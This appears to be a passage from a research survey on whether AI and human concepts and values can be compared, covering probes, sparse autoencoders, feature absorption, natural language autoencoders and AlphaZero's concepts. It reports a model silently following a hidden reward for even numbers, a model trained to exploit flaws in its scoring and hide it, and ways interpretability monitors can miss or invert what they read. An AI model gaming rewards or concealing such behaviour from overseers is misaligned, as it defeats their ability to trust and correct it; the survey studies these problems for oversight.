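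These results fit the theory only loosely. In the theory, learning is worst when half the answers are wrong. The statistical test instead measured how far each network was from the average alignment of all 491, wherever that average fell. A network whose representations had nothing to do with human ones would be near the 50% point, where a human teacher can't help it according to the theory. To benefit from low alignment in the way the theory describes, a network would have to disagree with people systematically and reverse what they told it. Some of the least aligned networks may represent images in a different but useful way. For example, every network in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

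Later studies support the benefits of high alignment but don't settle whether the relationship is U-shaped. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) found that vision models whose representations were closer to human brain activity also tended to be closer to each other and to generalise better. Muttenthaler and colleagues provide stronger causal evidence, because the networks they retrained to be more human-like also became better at few-shot learning and at detecting images unlike their training data. All of this work concerns image recognition. Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe alignment as "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning efficiently and coping with unusual inputs, not for having human values.

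### Predicting behaviour from representations of values

More recent work examines how language models represent values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model to follow one value changes its adherence to others. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its AI model Claude should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, using two training methods. They then tested the resulting models in 11,188 situations where two values supported different actions. For example, if a model's honesty score rose from 0.6 to 0.8 after training on fairness, the training had closed half of the remaining gap to a score of 1.

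The researchers tried to predict these effects of training from the similarity between values. The best methods compared a model's internal activity when it supported a value with its activity when it opposed that value. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects, while any symmetric measure of similarity could reach at most 0.89. When the researchers instead compared written descriptions of the values, the correlation was only 0.05, hardly better than chance, so a model can group values differently from the way their descriptions suggest.

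Liu and colleagues also trained one model on 64 different sets of six values. When the values in a set had similar internal representations, the model was more likely to keep to them after the researchers added a response violating them to the conversation (correlation 0.43). But these experiments compare a model's values with each other, so they don't test whether a model that represents honesty as people do is more honest.

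Some evidence suggests that a model can have a concept without acting on it. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise ten values in abstract descriptions. A probe is a simple formula that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity. In all six models tested, the probes also detected these values in stories and in reasoning about decisions. When the researchers pushed the activity along a probe's direction, the models' decisions shifted, but their interpretation of the abstract descriptions did not. A model's understanding of "equality" can therefore change separately from the weight equality has in its choices.

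Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a similar gap for practical judgements. They studied three language models that navigated small grids and shopped on a simulated website. In 34–58% of the grid decisions and 40–44% of the shopping decisions, a probe identified the better action but the model chose a worse one. Pushing the model's activity along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on its choices. Since the researchers trained the probe on the right answers, it may have combined information that the model never combined into a judgement. Even so, finding the relevant information inside a model doesn't show that the information guides the model's choices.

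Asking a model what it values isn't reliable either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models a standard questionnaire about values and 3,000 everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The correlation between the values a model reported and those reflected in its choices averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. The models could recognize the values, though. When asked to pick the option that best reflected a named value, four of them were right 89% of the time.

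Changes in a model's representations may not show whether its behaviour is getting better or worse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied models that became misaligned through narrow training and were realigned through further training. Their representations oscillated during both phases.

### Shared concepts with opposed preferences, and the reverse

Shared concepts don't guarantee shared values, even within a single network. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks, then used the choices to train a probe for how much a model, in its default role as a helpful assistant, preferred each task. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe gave harmless tasks higher scores than harmful ones. When the researchers told the model to play an evil character, the same probe scored the harmful tasks higher.

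The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. That correlation is weak, but the effect was much larger when the researchers changed the model's activity by adding the probe's direction to one task in each pair and subtracting it from the other. Across six characters, swapping which task got the addition and which got the subtraction raised the chance that the model chose a given task from about 5% to 95%. The characters seem to use much of the same machinery to represent an option as preferred, but they prefer different options. If an auditor found that an AI and a person both had a representation of "good", the auditor would still need to find out what each of them considered good.

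Human disagreement also suggests that similar representations don't guarantee similar values. The 47 people in Huang and colleagues' analysis had all been born in the United States and presumably shared most of the concepts in the dilemmas, but the correlations between their value profiles ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this variation is noise, since participants gave the same answer to repeated questions only 69% of the time, but noise alone is unlikely to produce such strong negative correlations.

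Agents with different concepts can also choose alike. In the river's usual condition, the human and the AI would both choose low nitrate over high, the human to protect the fish and the AI to keep the nitrate reading low. Huang and colleagues found that models from American and Chinese companies had almost identical value profiles, with correlations of at least 0.99. This doesn't show that the models have the same concepts, or even make the same choices, because each profile consists of ten averages over thousands of answers. If one model favours kindness in the first dilemma and security in the second, while another does the opposite, their profiles will still match.

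An assessment should therefore measure concepts and choices separately. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah reached a similar conclusion from data. They analysed several measures of alignment between people's goals and an agent's reward function and found two underlying factors, which they called "feature alignment" and "policy alignment".

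Even when two agents already choose alike, shared concepts make it easier to correct one of them later. Suppose the human rates the dosed river 1 when the fish are healthy and 0 when they are dying. An AI that distinguishes only high and low nitrate will see average ratings of 0.6 for high and 0.2 for low, and will learn to prefer high nitrate. That is an improvement, but the fish still die in 40% of the high-nitrate cases, and the AI can't tell those cases from the rest. An AI that also represents the health of the fish can learn from the same ratings that the human wants the fish to be healthy.

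## Translating AI concepts with interpretability tools

To find out whether the AI that manages the river represents the health of the fish, we have to look inside the network using *interpretability* research. Researchers call the vector that a layer produces for an input an *activation*. They usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this vector space, and that an activation extending further in that direction represents the concept more strongly. They can start from a human concept and look for its direction, or start from the network's directions and look for human labels. If no human label fits a direction, they can try to teach people the concept. More recently, they have also trained language models to describe activations in words.

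### Finding a human concept in a network

To fit a probe for "fish healthy", we show the AI inspector-labelled pictures of the river and record its activation z for each one. We then look for a vector v that makes v · z higher when the fish are healthy than when they are dying, and test v on pictures we left out of the fitting.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for the sparsest vector for which v · z was at least as high in every position with a concept as in every position without it, and checked this condition on held-out positions. In one late layer, the condition held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from Stockfish, another chess program. For the piece concepts,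 ten examples were often enough for nearly full accuracy.

A network may not use the information a probe finds, so Schut and colleagues also shifted AlphaZero's activations towards v while it worked on puzzles with the same theme. This could increase the share of puzzles it solved, and the vectors that had done best on held-out positions helped most.

A comparison of preferences needs only the concepts that matter to the human, which may be far fewer than the AI has. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz et al., 2024) treats a concept as a linear function of the hidden variables behind the data. It proves that, under its assumptions, n + 2 datasets are enough to identify n concepts when the data is filtered by concept, for example by keeping only pictures of dark red objects. By contrast, recovering all the hidden variables generally requires at least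 one intervention on each of them.

Designers can also build the translation in from the start with a *concept bottleneck*. The network first estimates whether each of a list of human concepts applies, such as "fish healthy" and "water clear", and then makes its decision from those estimates alone. A person can read the estimates and correct them. But if an estimate can be any number between 0 and 1, the network can learn to store other information in its exact value. For example, the difference between 0.93 and 0.94 could record the nitrate level, and a person who reads both as "fish healthy" would miss it.

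Probes have a similar weakness. Suppose the AI represents only nitrate. A probe for "fish healthy", fitted in the river's usual condition, will find the direction for low nitrate. It will do well on new pictures from the same river but fail after the dosing. Shifting the AI's activations along this direction will also change what it does, because its preferences depend on nitrate. The probe therefore passes both of Schut and colleagues' tests, even though it hasn't found the concept of fish health. Only pictures of healthy fish in high nitrate, or unhealthy fish in low nitrate, would expose the mistake.

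### Finding the network's own features

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for a network's concepts without starting from a human list. It approximates each activation x as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, and each f says how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty for active features, so that only a few dozen out of thousands are active at once. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) goes further and trains a model to predict such descriptions.

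*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels of this kind are informative. The researchers trained a second, smaller dictionary on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, which broke each feature into about four broader ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The researchers then gave a language model only the labels of the broader features and asked which of five original features they described. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

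Researchers can also train one dictionary on two models at once. Both models process the same texts, and each feature gets one strength per text but a separate direction in each model. A feature with a large direction in both models may represent a shared concept. This gives the two AI systems a common list of categories, but human concepts enter only when someone labels the features. The list is also unstable, since Song and colleagues found that features vary from one training run to another.

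### How the size of a dictionary changes the categories

*Feature splitting* occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. Under the set-based definition in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the narrower features together cover roughly the same inputs as the broad one and hardly overlap.

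Larger dictionaries can also combine categories. Leask and colleagues describe a small dictionary with three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger one may instead have nine features for combinations such as "blue square", because it can then represent each object with one active feature rather than two. These nine features are the common refinement of sorting by colour and sorting by shape, but the larger dictionary no longer has a feature for "blue".

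Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. When they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some made the smaller dictionary's approximations worse, because they repeated information it already had. Others improved the approximations, so they must have added information the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic concepts, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

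Choosing a dictionary size also means choosing the outcome categories for comparing preferences. If a small dictionary has "fish dying" and a large one has "fish diseased" and "fish starving", a human using the large one has to value two outcomes instead of one. This is manageable as long as someone notices the split and finds all the parts.

*Feature absorption*, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a general one, is harder to notice. In a dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature. The model could still spell "short". When the researchers removed the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to give S as the word's first letter. Removing the feature had little effect if they first took the "starts with S" direction out of it.

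The penalty for active features causes this. In a simplified version that Chanin and colleagues built, a general concept is present in 25% of inputs, and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. If each concept has its own feature, an average of 0.30 features are active per input. If the specific feature also carries the general concept's direction, the general feature can stay inactive whenever the specific one is active. This lowers the average to 0.25, and the approximation is just as good.

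Absorption could mislead someone who monitors the fish. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for "fish dying", but a narrower feature for "fish dying in low-nitrate water" absorbs it. In the usual river, the general feature is active in 90% of the states with dying fish. After the dosing, it is active in only 11% of such states, because most of the dying fish are now in low-nitrate water. An alarm that relied on the general feature would then miss most of the states with dying fish.

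Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. It notes that these rates measure disagreement with probes fitted to human labels, so a dictionary with a high rate could still describe the model correctly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that absorption still damages the hierarchies in current dictionaries for images. *C²R* (2026) reports that encouraging consistency across inputs during training substantially reduces both splitting and absorption.

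In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no dictionary feature recognised first letters as well as an ordinary probe. A probe is therefore the better tool if we already know which concept the human cares about. Dictionaries are more useful for discovering categories nobody thought to look for.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Some of a network's concepts may have no human label. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, using positions where two versions of it chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had searched, and looked for a vector that scored the chosen line higher at every step.

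They kept a concept only if it passed two filters. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to learn it from example positions and then choose the right moves in new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, patterns from AlphaZero's games had to account for the concept better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

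Four grandmasters then each tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But each had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, and the fourth grandmaster solved just one more than before. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, and the later puzzles may have been easier, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The players' comments are also evidence of learning. One concept combined restricting the opponent's pieces with plans that break the usual principles, such as giving up the queen for long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied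 it solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards. Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept but missed AlphaZero's move in a later one.

Chess is an unusually favourable case, because the player and the program see the same board and both want to win. A grandmaster who learns a concept gets a better way to reach a goal they already had. Someone who learns one of the river AI's concepts would still have to decide whether to value it, and would have no score to check that decision against.

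### New words

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes adding new words, or *neologisms*, to the language that people and AI systems share. In their method, researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it. People can then use the word in ordinary sentences.

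Hewitt and colleagues created words for the human concepts of length and diversity, and another for the model's own concept of a good response. The words for length and diversity let them control how long responses were and get more varied responses. These tests show that a model can learn a word for a human concept. Schut and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that people can learn a machine's concept.

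### Training a model to describe activations

A *natural language autoencoder* replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. They start by training both copies on summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude, then reward the first for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

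One of their experiments comes close to testing a translated preference. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, though the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one point in the instructions. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, so the description had captured something that influenced the choice. But the edit changed what the model took to be rewarded, which is closer to a belief about the situation than to a preference.

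The descriptions also helped in audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring and to hide this. Agents with access to the descriptions could find the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

However, individual claims in the descriptions are often false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that in the descriptions for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details were. It also describes an experiment in which researchers started the training on deliberately false descriptions of a smaller model's activations. The finished system captured 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started normally, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason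 is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information needed for reconstruction.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that descriptions mean what they seem to mean. As in the toggle switch problem, suppose the first model swapped "healthy" and "dying" in every description and the second swapped them back. The reconstructions would be just as accurate, but a human reader would believe the opposite of the truth. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, similarly argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

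Denamganaï also tested how much readers learn from the descriptions. For about 90 conversations with each of two models, a reader had to pick out a true account of the conversation from among several false ones that differed in one or two claims. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, an AI reader scored 12% from the descriptions for one model and about 25% for the other. It scored 92–100% from the conversation itself. Readers did much better at the easier task of telling which conversation a description came from. For one of the models, a reconstructor that had never trained with the describer worked just as well from its descriptions, so a secret code between the two halves of the autoencoder did not explain the low scores.

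Descriptions of a model's activations can still contain information missing from the model's answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge an author's age or native language, or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Using several layers and briefly penalising false claims improved the descriptions further, but long training removed some kinds of information from them.

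Neither change helped Bazzani and Mossing tell whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have answered without the hint. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about this. However, Denamganaï fitted probes that found such information in the activations of two other models, even though the descriptions never mentioned the hint. At least in those models, the translation left it out. This matters for preferences because they also concern what an agent would choose if its options were different.

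An *activation oracle* answers specific questions about an activation. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used one to extract a secret word from a model trained to give hints about the word without saying it. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. Such an oracle would resemble the human-simulating reporter.

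A translation of an AI's concepts may also become inaccurate as the AI keeps learning. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on one model could also describe lightly retrained versions of it, though reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model they tested.

### Comparing preferences through a translation

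To find out with these tools whether the human and the AI agree about the dosing, we first need to know which variables the human's utility depends on. Fish health is an obvious one, but the human may also care about the village's drinking water without having thought about nitrate. No tool for reading the AI can supply this information, because it is about the human.

Next we fit a probe for fish health and test it in the conditions the AI's optimisation would produce. To get examples before the AI doses the river, we could dose a tank and have inspectors check the fish. The error bound for translation maps guarantees that the probe's readings will rank the dosed river below the usual one if its error rates in the two conditions add up to less than 0.22, the human's loss from the dosing. For that guarantee, a probe that is wrong 10% of the time in the usual river must be wrong less than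 12% of the time after the dosing, when the nitrate probe would be wrong 76% of the time.

We then have to find out how the AI ranks the outcomes. We can offer it choices between states with the same nitrate level but different fish health. An AI that cares only about nitrate will be indifferent between these. We can also offer it choices between states where only the nitrate differs, and shift its activations along the fish-health direction to see whether its choices change. Once we have its ranking of the four cells, we can compare it with the human's.

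| Step | What researchers have shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find what the human's utility depends on | Observers can infer a preference when they already have a list of ways the person might see the task | A method for concerns that nobody has listed |
| Locate each variable in the AI | Probes can find many human concepts in chess programs and language models | A guarantee for concepts that do not correspond to a direction |
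| Test the match where optimisation leads | Probes and descriptions work on some new cases | Tests on states that the AI's own optimisation would produce |
| Find how the AI ranks the outcomes | Changing an activation can change a model's choices | A full ranking over translated outcomes |
| Compare the two rankings | The mathematics works once both rankings have the same inputs | An example with a person and a trained AI |

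No study described here carries out the whole sequence. The third step is the largest gap, because it requires predicting what the AI will do before anyone has established its preferences. Testers could search for states that the AI ranks highly and check the probe on them, but the search may miss states that a more capable system would find.

### Should people learn AI concepts, or AI use human ones?

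Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words because humans and machines divide the world differently. A familiar label also encourages people to see what they expect. When researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they named it the "sentiment neuron", although what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. A new word would remind people to look for those differences.

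Hewitt and colleagues argue that AI systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap rather than close it as AI improves, since they will rely on ideas that people haven't had. They accept that a long description in existing words may serve as well as a new word, but point out that we could hardly talk about houses if we had to describe one every time. For checking an AI's preferences, a word's length matters less than whether people can apply it correctly to new cases, which is what the grandmasters' final puzzles tested.

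A more serious difficulty is that people can learn only so much. The concepts in the chess study had passed strict filters for teachability, and the students were among the best players in the world. Even if a person needed only an hour per concept, learning the 98,304 features in the largest of Leask and colleagues' dictionaries would take about 47 years of full-time work. People would have to choose which concepts to learn, and they might leave out one that the AI's preferences depend on.

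The alternative is to make AI systems work with human categories. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) proposes that people should decide which things exist in a situation, and machines should infer the processes those things take part in. It gives people this role because they live in the situation and are accountable for the results, so the argument doesn't depend on machines being unable to form good categories. This would also make an AI's preferences easier to check, since they would already be about things that people recognise.

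But restricting an AI to human concepts may make it less capable, since AlphaZero's best ideas came partly from ignoring human principles. Human categories also leave things out. If an AI could represent only the health of the fish, it might protect them in a way that poisoned the village's water, and neither it nor the human would have a category for the harm.

An AI that uses human concepts can act on what people want. To check what the AI itself wants, people can learn its concepts. If people in the village had no word for nitrate and the AI could report only on fish, its reports before the dosing would suggest that it wanted healthy fish. The villagers would have to learn about nitrate before they could ask whether the AI would still want low nitrate if the fish were dying.
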